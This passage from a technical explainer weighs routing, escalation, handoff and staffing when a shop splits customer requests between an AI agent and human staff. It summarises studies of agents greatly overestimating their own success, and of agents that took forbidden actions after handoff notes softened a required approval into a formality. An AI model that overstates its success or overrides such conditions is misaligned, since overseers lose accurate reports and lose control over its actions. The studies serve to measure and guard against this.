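| Share in failing classes | Perfect routing saves | Catches 80%, diverts 5% | Catches 60%, diverts 1% |
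|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $19,750 | $12,060 | $11,100 |
| 5% | $6,580 | $1,090 | $3,110 |
| 3% | $3,950 | −$1,110 | $1,520 |
| 1% | $1,320 | −$3,300 | −$80 |

If the class's share is below about 4%, the shop is better off giving the agent everything than using the original setting. The stricter setting remains useful down to about 1%. For rarer classes, the shop needs a router that almost never raises a false alarm, which usually means a fixed rule based on a reliable field. For example, a rule that sends every refund paid with a gift card to staff can work for a very small class.

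The calculation assumes that misrouted requests are typical of their class, and they may not be. A multi-item refund that a classifier mistakes for a simple one may be simpler than most multi-item refunds. If Agent A fails on only 20% of the missed refunds, each costs $8.50 on average with the agent and $10 with staff, so missing them saves money. The shop can test the assumption by checking the outcomes of missed requests separately.

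### Escalation by the agent itself

An agent that can escalate has more information than any router at intake, because it can use everything it has read and done so far. But it has to judge its own chance of success and weigh it against the cost of a person's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose escalation threshold matches Chow's, tested these two abilities separately.

They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models predicted human decisions recorded in four large datasets: whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic and which of two films a user would rate higher. Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received the case and a *signal*, a sentence on how accurately a simple statistical rule predicts such cases, and made its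 prediction. For example, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

All eight models escalated less when the signal indicated higher accuracy, but their overall escalation rates differed widely. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and calculated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This *implicit threshold* was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the largest Qwen model, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, meaning the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

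With a break-even failure rate of 23.75%, the shop would want its agent to escalate requests with less than about a 76% chance of success. If the agent had GPT-5-mini's threshold, it would usually keep requests with a 60% chance. With Llama 4 Maverick's threshold, it would usually hand over requests with a 90% chance, and staff would soon be doing most of its work.

The researchers estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy indirectly. They removed the accuracy signal, measured how often the model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate when the signal was present. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, at 80% estimated and 78% actual accuracy, but only because underestimates of up to 38 points on loans offset overestimates of up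 to 27 points on toxic comments. Overconfidence also didn't predict a model's escalation threshold. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy and still escalated very readily. The method assumes that a model treats its own estimate just as it treats a figure in the prompt.

The researchers then tried to correct the models' decisions about when to escalate. They told the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They also let the models reason at greater length. The table shows how often each model made the lower-cost choice.

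| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much alone. With more reasoning, Qwen made better predictions but escalated less, so it acted too often. Together, the two changes raised the score by 17 points. The runs with more reasoning used 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others, so their results are less precise.

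Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B worked far better. The training examples showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, even on the film dataset, which it had not seen in training. But without the signal, its score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. With errors four times as costly as escalations, the setting where the exact figure matters most, it scored only 48% to 68%.

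Training therefore taught the model to use a success rate but not to estimate its own. The signal gives the share of predictions that are right for cases with a certain visible feature, so it closely resembles the record of a task class. A shop with such records can compare them with the break-even rate in a line of code, without asking the agent. The study also covers only yes-or-no predictions with known costs, and none of its eight models is among the strongest of 2026.

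#### Confidence on longer tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied agents working on 100 real, multi-step coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each agent, a second copy of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success before the work, at three points during it and after it. The copy that estimated beforehand could read the code but not run or change it.

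Copies of all three agents greatly overestimated the agents' chances of success. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but the estimates its copies made after the work averaged 77%. The figures were 35% and 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 27% and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates also barely separated good work from bad, with discrimination between 0.51 and 0.58 after the work and between 0.53 and 0.64 before it. Estimates made beforehand were slightly better for every model, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the model that reviews it more confident.

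Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Confidence fell as the work progressed in 97% of Claude's tasks, but it fell about as much in those that succeeded as in those that failed. Gemini was a partial exception, as its discrimination rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at the halfway point. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered all the estimates by a similar amount, which doesn't help anyone choose which tasks to hand over.

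### Escalating partway through

The estimates in that study came from asking a model for a number. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) instead calculates the chance of success from signals measured while the model writes, such as how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next words. The method, Bayesian self-escalation, passes the work to a stronger model, not to a person. It starts from the weaker model's usual success rate, expressed as log-odds. For each new signal, it divides how common the signal was in past successful attempts by how common it was in past failed ones, then adds the logarithm of that ratio.

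At each step, the simplest version of the method applies the break-even rule, but counts only the work still to be done. Let *b* be the current estimate of the chance of success, *r* the cost of the remaining work, *h* the cost of escalating, *e* the cost of a wrong answer and *q* the failure rate of the stronger model. The weaker model escalates when:

1 − b > q + (h − r)/e

Shaikh shows that this rule can escalate too early because it ignores the value of waiting for more evidence. In his simulation, it escalated 62% of queries at the first step. A version that accounted for that value escalated only 40% overall and produced more correct answers (96.0% against 93.4%) at a lower cost.

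He identifies "confidently wrong" answers as the main way the method fails. When he simulated this by giving 30% of the failing cases the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Escalations also fell, from 47% to 37% of queries, although more were needed. No threshold can fix this, because the estimate itself is wrong.

Shaikh also tried a simpler version with a fixed threshold on 257 short programming tasks, using two small Qwen coding models. The weaker model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the stronger one 80.9%. With the threshold at 50%, the system escalated 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7%. It generated about as much text as the weaker model did alone, because it abandoned many hopeless attempts early. Waiting until each attempt finished before deciding required about 40% more text for the same accuracy. However, the estimate's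 discrimination rose from 0.51 near the start of an attempt to 0.76 at the end, so a system that stops early saves more text but has less evidence for its decision.

Most of that saving would disappear if the work went to a person. The shop's agent costs $0.50 per request and an employee costs $8, so stopping the agent halfway saves only $0.25. The test also involved no lasting actions, and the stronger model could start again. The stronger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks the weaker model failed, and staff may similarly struggle with the same refunds as the agent. The method also needs word-by-word probabilities, which many companies that rent out models don't provide.

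An agent's actions can reveal trouble without any estimate of confidence. *LEASH* (2026), which also hands over to a stronger model, gives examples of agents operating a computer. One agent repeatedly opened, inspected and closed the same thing until the stronger agent took over at step 8 and used the keyboard instead. Another got stuck in a presentation program's menus until the stronger agent took over at step 11 and finished the job from the command line. Software outside the agent can count such repetitions, but a few successful examples don't show how often counting them catches a failure in time.

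### Handing over a half-finished task

An employee who takes over midway needs to know what the agent has done. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things to pass on:

- the original request, word for word
- what the agent has done, what it tried without success and how things stand now
- why it escalated, with the evidence
- the saved state of the work, so that it can resume
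- suggested next steps, clearly marked as suggestions

For the shop, the account of what the agent has done should start with any promises to the customer and any actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or giving personal details to a stranger. Draft replies and searches can go lower, because an employee can discard or repeat them. A refund falls in between, because the shop can ask for the money back but may not get it.

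KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much such information helps when one coding agent takes over from another. They interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and had successors continue from the same files, some with nothing else and others with the full log, a free-form summary or structured notes. With any of these additions, the typical successor needed 20% to 59% fewer steps than with the files alone. The effect on success was smaller, and for two of the three successor models the gains from notes were not statistically significant. The full log saved the most steps, but it brought the successor's opening instructions to a median of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 with notes. An employee won't read that much to handle one refund, so a person will need the notes.

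Giving the next model a full log can also mislead it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) moved coding tasks partway through from a cheap model to a strong one. Of the tasks that reached a handoff, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone solved 60.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 79.2%. When Opus took over with Haiku's full log, it solved only 69.2%, at $1.61 per task instead of the $0.72 it cost alone. The researchers calculated that discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would keep the success rate at 79.2% and cost $0.90 per task, including Haiku's wasted work. When Opus received Haiku's edited files without the log, it solved 72.4%. With a pair of GPT-5.6 models, the stronger one solved 67.5% with the log and 79.7% without it, but continuing with the log cost $0.36 per task, compared with $0.51 for starting again. The log did much less harm in web research,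 where the stronger GPT model recovered nearly all of its advantage after taking over.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a log helps. The most likely explanation is that KC and Budathoki's successors were similar in size to the agent they replaced, whereas Ganz and colleagues used a much stronger successor, which the weaker model's mistakes could only hinder. If staff are better than the agent at the tasks it hands over, they are probably more like the stronger successor, and would need the facts of what happened but not the agent's interpretation of them. Neither study tested this with people.

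Handoff notes can also turn a condition into a remark. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it. The handoff note calls the approval a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document. When agents received 64 notes, most of them damaged in such ways, they chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. This fell to zero after the researchers restored four items to each note: an explicit stop label, the unmet condition, the person who can resolve it and a safe alternative. The stop label mattered most, since restoring only the other three left 7.0%. An experienced employee might question a vague note that these agents trusted, but "Do not refund until the card company replies" is still much safer than "card company's reply pending".

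#### Why a late handoff costs more

Suppose the shop's agent stops halfway through a multi-item refund, before paying anything. The shop has spent $0.25 on the agent. An employee then spends $1 of time on the notes and $8 on the work, and the usual 5% failure rate adds $2. The total is $11.25, compared with $10 if staff had handled the refund from the start.

Suppose the agent pays the wrong amount and then escalates. The agent's work costs $0.50 and the notes again cost $1. Recovering the money and explaining the mistake takes $6 of the employee's time on top of the usual $8. If the confusion also doubles the failure rate to 10%, failures add $4. The total is $19.50, nearly twice the cost of sending the refund to staff at the start, but much less than the $40.50 cost of a failure that nobody catches.

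A handoff gets harder once the agent has tried something and failed, even if the attempt did no lasting damage. In KC and Budathoki's tests, successors given only the files took the most steps when the handoff came just after an agent had responded to a failed check. They could see that the code had changed but not what had gone wrong.

The shop can reduce these costs by having the agent prepare the whole refund first and adding a check just before payment. Sometimes the agent only needs to ask a person a question. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a support agent whose customer has two active orders and asks to cancel one. The agent sends a person a short question with a set of possible answers, and uses a default if nobody replies in time. The default should be something the shop can undo, such as putting both orders on hold.

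### Choosing between class rules and self-escalation

Class rules should come first where the agent has a measured record of failing at recognisable kinds of work. They act before anything irreversible happens and don't depend on the agent's assessment of its own ability. Self-escalation can help only if it catches failures among the tasks the rules leave with the agent, where failures are rarer.

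The shop's classifier leaves 8,375 requests a month with Agent A, which fails on about 312 of them. Suppose the agent escalates half of the requests it would fail at and 5% of the others, always before paying anything. Each failure avoided saves $29.25, and each needless escalation wastes $10.75. The shop saves about $4,570 and wastes about $4,330, for a net gain of only about $240 a month. If the agent needlessly escalated only 2%, the net gain would be about $2,840 a month.

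Current agents may be well short of this. To catch half of its failures while needlessly escalating 5% of the tasks it would have completed correctly, an agent would need a discrimination of about 0.88, assuming that its confidence scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. At 0.64, the best figure that Kaddour and colleagues report, it would catch only about 13% of its failures, and the shop would lose about $3,170 a month. A longer queue for staff would make needless escalations even more expensive.

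Specific events are probably a better basis for escalation than general doubt. An agent could escalate when it lacks a permission it needs, when a tool has failed twice, or when the customer has had to repeat a request. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that combines the two approaches. The system can propose a handoff based on a language model's signals, but a fixed rule determines whether the handoff happens, using running counts of the agent's requests for clarification and the customer's requests for a person. The system resets these counts when the subject changes, so that an earlier difficulty doesn't send an easy question to staff.

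Relying on self-escalation alone makes most sense when an operator has no basis for class rules, such as when a service is new and has no record of outcomes, or when failures share no visible feature. Even then, the operator should first test how well the agent's escalations identify its failures, and should limit the agent to actions a person can undo.

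## Staffing the people who take over

The shop's calculations so far assume that an employee is free whenever the router sends a request. In practice, requests wait in a queue, and the wait grows much faster than the workload. In the simplest queueing model, one person handles requests that arrive at random moments and vary in length. If that person can complete *m* requests an hour and *a* arrive, the average time from arrival to completion, in hours, is:

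T = 1 / (m − a)

A person who can complete 10 requests an hour and receives 8 an hour finishes each one an average of half an hour after it arrives. If 9.5 arrive each hour, the average rises to two hours. A 19% increase in workload makes the delay four times as long because a person who is busy 95% of the time has little spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

### How many people the shop needs

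The shop's classifier sends staff 1,625 requests a month. Suppose these arrive over 160 working hours, or about 10 an hour, and each takes 15 minutes, which at $32 an hour gives the earlier labour cost of $8 per request. Two employees can complete only 8 requests an hour, so the shop needs at least three. With three, a request waits about 24 minutes on average before somebody starts on it, and with four, about 3 minutes. Both figures come from the Erlang C formula, which extends the model above to several people.

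If the router made no mistakes, staff would get 1,500 requests a month, and the wait with three employees would be 14 minutes. Routing errors add only 8% to the work but make the wait about two-thirds longer. Escalation can do more harm, because an agent that passes on half of its likely failures and 5% of everything else adds about 560 requests a month. Staff then get nearly 14 requests an hour, but three employees can complete only 12, so the backlog keeps growing.

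The $8 per request also leaves out staff's idle time. Three salaries come to $15,360 a month, while 1,625 requests at $8 come to $13,000. The difference cuts the fallback's monthly saving, after routing errors, from $12,060 to $9,700. A fourth employee would cut it to about $4,600. Hiring one makes sense only if the shorter wait is worth more than $3.15 per request, which seems doubtful on an ordinary day.

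Splitting a small team by task makes waits longer. Suppose the router works perfectly, and the shop assigns two of its three employees to multi-item refunds and one to disputed charges. All three are as busy as before, but refunds wait 24 minutes and disputes 54, compared with 14 minutes for both when anyone can take either kind. Specialists therefore have to be noticeably better at their kind of task to make up for the delay.

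### Bursts of work

These averages assume that requests reach staff independently. Fallback requests often arrive together, because a single fault can make the agent fail at a whole class of tasks at once.

Suppose the courier's tracking service goes down for two hours. The agent can't answer questions about order status, so all 25 that arrive each hour go to staff, on top of their usual work. With three employees, the backlog reaches about 44 requests when the service returns. The team can normally handle fewer than two extra requests an hour, so it needs about 24 working hours, or three days, to catch up. Four employees would need about six hours. If a new version of the model made the agent fail at a class of requests it used to handle, the extra work would last longer, until somebody fixed the agent.

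Paying enough people to stand by for the worst hour of the year would use up the whole saving. It's cheaper to train employees from other departments to step in, and to sort the work by whether it can wait. In the tracking example, the shop could tell customers about the fault and let the agent, instead of staff, answer their questions once the service is back.

The shop can also leave more work with the agent during a burst. A multi-item refund costs $10.50 more with Agent A than with staff, and a disputed charge costs $18.50 more. If adding one more request to the queue costs customers $12 in delays, multi-item refunds should go back to the agent while disputes stay with people. Classes that people handle because of a hard limit should stay with people however long the queue gets.

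### Deferring less when the queue is long

Saketos and colleagues work out this adjustment for a language model that answers questions, backed by a group of experts. For each question, the model generates 20 answers and picks the most common one. Its confidence is the share of the 20 that match that answer. The system either gives the user this answer or sends the question to the experts' queue.

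The cost in each round is:

cost = c_hold × B + c_exp × A + c_e × (1 − A) × (1 − Y)

*B* is the number of questions in the queue, *A* is 1 if the system defers the new question and 0 if it doesn't, and *Y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. The system incurs a penalty for each waiting question, each deferral and each wrong answer it gives. In the main experiments, the penalty is 0.03 per round for each waiting question, 0.25 for a deferral and 1 for a wrong answer. The experts complete a question in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions.

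If *h* is the chance that the model is right, the best policy defers when:

h < 1 − M(b)/c_e

Here M(b) is the full cost of deferring one more question when *b* are already waiting, including the delay it causes. In the last round, nothing can arrive behind the new question, so the delay consists only of its own expected wait:

M(b) = 0.25 + 0.03 × ((b + 1)/0.35 − 1)

When the queue is empty, the system should defer answers less than 69% likely to be right. The threshold falls to 35% with four questions waiting and to 9% with seven. If waiting carried no penalty, the threshold would be 75%, as under Chow's rule. In earlier rounds, a deferred question can also delay later ones.

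An answer with a 40% chance of being right therefore goes to an expert when the queue is quiet and straight to the user when it is busy. This minimises the total cost, but the user may not agree that it is the best choice. An operator who adopts such a rule should check that the holding cost matches the actual cost of a delay, because if it is set too high, users will be sent bad answers to keep the queue short.

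#### Learning only from deferred questions

The policy depends on how often the model is right at each level of confidence. The system can measure this only from deferred questions that an expert has answered, because it gets no feedback on whether the model's answers were right when it gives them to users.

This can lock in an early mistake, as with the router that Montreuil and colleagues study. Suppose the model is right half the time at some confidence level. There is a one-in-eight chance that the first three answers experts check will all be right. If that happens, a system that relies on the average so far will estimate the model's accuracy at 100% and stop deferring at that level.

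Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate, roughly the lowest accuracy that the results so far haven't ruled out. For a run of 100,000 questions, *n* right answers in a row give an estimate of about e^(−14/n). Three right answers raise it to only 1%, and 20 raise it to 50%, so the system keeps deferring and learning. The estimate starts at zero at every level, so the system defers heavily at first, as far as the queue allows. A company that copies this approach can expect its staff to be busiest just after launch.

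The researchers tested the method in simulations built from three sets of questions: school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (NuminaMath) and medical exams (MedMCQA). The table shows the results for the model Qwen3-4B over 100,000 questions. Each number is the extra loss, measured in wrong answers, compared with a policy that knows the model's true accuracy from the start.

| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
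|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic estimate | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Pessimistic estimate, less cautious | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Average so far | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Model's confidence taken as its accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Less cautious estimate, ignoring the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

The less cautious version of the pessimistic estimate did best in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. On NuminaMath, where the model's confidence was a good guide to accuracy, trusting that confidence worked better than the standard version of the estimate. On the medical questions, confidence was a poor guide, and the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. Ignoring the experts' queue made little difference on GSM8K because the model got about 95% of the questions right and the queue was nearly always empty.

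Relying on the average so far made the outcome depend heavily on luck. For one smaller model on NuminaMath, the extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs of the same simulation.

In a separate simulation, the model alone answered 68% of questions correctly. The whole system answered 77% correctly when experts could complete one question every five rounds, 91% when they could complete three every five rounds, and 99% when they could complete one per round.

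#### When experts make mistakes

These figures count every deferred question as correct because they assume experts are always right. If experts also fail, deferring helps less, and the threshold drops by their failure rate, just as the break-even rate for a class rises with that failure rate. Expert errors would also distort what the system learns. When an expert wrongly rejects a right answer, the system records a failure by the model, so the model looks worse and more questions go to experts. Experts would probably make this mistake fairly often on medical exam questions.

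The simulations also assume that questions arrive independently, which leaves out bursts, and that hard questions take experts no longer than easy ones. Saketos and colleagues mention that low-confidence questions may take longer to review. If so, the queue would grow faster than their policy accounts for.

In this system, the model answers every question before the system decides whether to defer, so the expert's work can also be used to grade the model. The shop's staff, however, get disputed charges that the agent has never tried, so the shop can't use their work to grade the agent unless the agent also attempts those requests in a test copy of the shop's system.

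### Losing skill in the agent's classes

Employees who handle refunds and disputes every day stay in practice at them but get out of practice at the work the agent does, which matters if the shop ever has to withdraw the agent.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic process and take over when it fails. They need manual skill to stabilise the process and an understanding of it to diagnose the fault, but physical skills deteriorate without use. In studies she cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting.

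Selective fallback avoids part of this problem because staff do real work every day instead of watching a screen. For the shop, having enough people is a bigger worry than their skill. Without the agent, about 62 requests an hour would reach staff, and the shop would need 16 people instead of three. Most of them would be new to the job, but they could probably learn to change an address in an afternoon. Lost skill matters more in work that takes years to learn, such as medicine.

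The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced endoscopists, each with more than 2,000 procedures, who had got used to AI assistance during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths (adenomas) in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had used the AI. But the study was observational, and *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) notes that other researchers have disputed whether the AI caused the decline.

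#### How much practice people need

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, uses a formula from Singh and colleagues for the least share of the work in which people must stay engaged to keep their skill. Let *r* be the AI's failure rate, *f* the rate at which people learn from its failures, *g* the rate at which they forget and *h* the share of cases that they work through themselves. If *s* is a person's skill and α is the AI's, then in each period:

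change in skill = (α − s)(1 − r)[f r h − g(1 − h)]

The first term in the square brackets is learning, which requires a person to be engaged and the AI to fail sometimes. The second is forgetting, which grows with the share of cases left to the AI. Skill stays constant when the two are equal:

h = g / (f r + g)

If people forget at a tenth of the rate at which they learn from failures (g/f = 0.1), they must work on 50% of cases when the AI fails at 10% of them, and on 91% when it fails at 1%. A better AI therefore requires more human practice, because it provides fewer failures to learn from. With Bauer's rough values for real occupations, the share is about 75% for software development and 92% for radiology.

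This is theoretical, and Bauer says his values are right only in sign and order of magnitude. The formula also applies only to people less skilled than the AI, because the model assumes that anyone at or above the AI's level keeps their skill without practice. In the shop, it would cover only the three easy classes, where Agent A does better than staff.

The most doubtful assumption is that people learn only from the AI's failures. Bauer also considers what happens if cases that the AI gets right teach something. Let *k* be how much such a case teaches, as a fraction of what a failure teaches:

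h = g / (f(k + r(1 − k)) + g)

The next table shows the required share, again with g/f = 0.1.

| What a case the AI gets right teaches, compared with a failure | AI fails at 10% | AI fails at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 91% |
| A tenth as much | 34% | 48% |
| Half as much | 15% | 17% |
| Just as much | 9% | 9% |

If people learn even a tenth as much from a successful case as from a failure, the required share at a 1% failure rate drops from 91% to 48%. The share still rises as the AI improves, but the increase hardly matters at higher values of *k*.

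Bauer argues that *k* is close to zero, because people judge badly when they check an AI's suggestion. But how well people check suggestions doesn't show how much they learn from doing the work. An employee who changes an address from start to finish, without seeing the agent's attempt, practises the same steps whether or not the agent would have got it right, so *k* is probably much nearer to 1 for that kind of practice. Singh and colleagues also consider a version in which people learn from the AI when it works. In that version, the required share is the same at every failure rate.

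The shop's decision depends on which version is right. Giving staff 9% of the easy requests would cost about $6,700 a month more than leaving those requests with the agent, while giving staff 91% would cost about $68,000 a month more, far more than the fallback saves.

#### Whether practice is worth paying for

A company might also reasonably decide to let some skills go. In Singh and colleagues' model of a single firm, the firm invests less in practice when it expects the AI to fail less often, because it will rarely need the skill. It does so even though each worker would need more practice to keep the skill. The firm concentrates on its least skilled workers, who improve most from a given amount of practice, and aims only for the level at which they can take over.

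The pattern can change when workers are free to leave. Some will prefer employers whose jobs build valuable skills, so a firm may have reason to give more practice to its better workers, whose added skill is worth most to other employers. Singh and colleagues derive this from a model and don't test it on real firms.

Practice is much cheaper if staff fit it into idle time. If the shop employs four people to cope with bursts, they are idle for more than a third of their hours. The shop is already paying for those hours, so having staff handle an easy request costs $0.79 more than using the agent, instead of $8.79 more. Practising on 9% of the easy requests would then cost about $600 a month. The router could stop sending these requests whenever a queue forms, so that practice doesn't delay customers who need a person.

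### Keeping the agent's answer out of sight

An employee who takes over a request midway, unlike one who handles it from the start, often sees what the agent would have done, and a wrong suggestion can be hard to ignore.

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, after being shown ratings they believed a new AI product had suggested. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

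The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe came from an AI, not how often a real product would mislead them. Experience may protect people better in other settings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the markings and 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the difference from the mammography result could partly be chance.

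The risk for fallback staff could be larger or smaller than in these studies. Agent A is wrong on half of the multi-item refunds and 70% of the disputed charges, so its suggestions in those classes would mislead staff more often than the radiologists were misled. But an employee who knows the agent failed to complete a request has good reason to distrust its conclusions.

A simple precaution is to leave the agent's proposed solution out of the handoff notes and show it only after the employee has chosen one. Singh and colleagues list a similar rule, that workers commit to a judgement before consulting the AI, among the ways institutions keep people's skills in use.

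### A day made up of hard cases

Before the shop introduced the agent, one request in 20 was a disputed charge. Now about one in four of the requests that the router sends to staff is a disputed charge, and half are multi-item refunds. An employee who used to deal with one or two angry customers a day may now deal with several in a morning.

Bainbridge warned that automation can leave people with an "arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer couldn't automate, with little thought for how to support them (quoted in Inner Airmanship, 2018). She also argued that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder (quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020). For instance, an employee who no longer sees ordinary refunds may be slower to notice what is odd about an unusual one.

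There seems to be little direct evidence on how much strain a workload of mostly hard requests causes, or whether it makes people fail more often. Removing easy requests could hurt, because they may give people a rest between hard ones, or help, because they are dull and some employees would be glad to lose them.

Even a small effect would matter in a busy team. The figure of 15 minutes per request may date from when most requests were easy. If the harder mix takes 18 minutes on average, three employees can complete 10 requests an hour, slightly fewer than arrive, and the queue never clears. The 5% failure rate may be out of date for the same reason. The shop should measure both figures on the work staff do now, and look separately at the last hours of a shift, when tiredness is most likely to show.

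A larger company could test the effect directly by giving some randomly chosen employees only hard requests for a few months and others a mix that includes easy ones. It could then compare how long the two groups take over the hard requests, how often they fail at them and how many people leave. With only three employees, the shop would learn little from such a test. It could include some easy requests in everyone's day anyway, since the staff need the practice.

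## Revising the division as models and work change

The shop's failure rates come from a few months of requests to one version of Agent A. They can go out of date when the shop replaces the model, changes the agent's tools or permissions, or starts getting different requests. They may also have been wrong from the start if the tests used to measure them didn't resemble real use.

### When the model is replaced

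A company often can't keep using the model it has measured, because the provider retires the model and every request to it then fails. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with over a dozen products built on language models that has to replace models about every 12 months.

Few developers seem to test much when a model they use is retired. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied recorded code changes in which open-source projects moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mention an evaluation or regression tests, though some developers may have tested without mentioning it. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the provider had shut the old model down. Of the late changes that reviewers confirmed, only 40% repaired something in use, so the 82% figure is not the share of applications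 that broke.

A new model can change the results on a single task completely. METR compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on publicly available tasks from its time-horizon suite, on which it typically gives each model eight attempts:

| Task | Opus 4.5 succeeded | Opus 4.6 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Local research | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression (finding a formula that fits data) | 0% | 83% |
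| Research engineering: training a chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Research engineering: code-contest inference in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Research engineering: small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Research engineering: repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

METR listed these six tasks because Opus 4.5 had not mastered them. A model can't score below 0%, so the list could hardly have shown any losses, and it doesn't show how much performance on a typical task changes. METR does observe that the research-engineering tasks involve optimisation and that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at such work. A company that had given optimisation tasks to people because of Opus 4.5's record would have had good reason to retest them with Opus 4.6.

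#### Tasks that get worse

The best evidence of losses is in Xu and Wu's *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026). They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. When they shuffled the model labels and applied the same test, they found almost no changes, so chance can't explain the results below.

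| Update | Questions | Change in average score | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad maths | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
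| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad maths | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made performance worse on some questions, even where the average rose. The shares are probably higher than the shop would see in its easy classes, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks with many questions that the models got right only some of the time. They also tested single questions, not agents working through several steps.

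It would help to know whether the losses fall into recognisable classes, and there is some evidence that tasks with strict output formats are at risk. When Xu and Wu scored the instruction-following answers more leniently on formatting, GPT-5.6 Sol's loss shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. In a small manual check of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that tasks requiring structured data in JSON format changed most between models, while database and login functions stayed stable. If an agent sends a badly formatted instruction to the payment system, a refund may never be issued.

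Updating a model can also cause failures on tasks that were easy for the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of small open models and found that between 2.6% and 55.2% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the update and the benchmark. The old model had shown low confidence in most of the answers lost on multiple-choice questions, but its confidence did not reliably predict which answers would be lost on programming tasks.

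### When the tools or the agent's autonomy change

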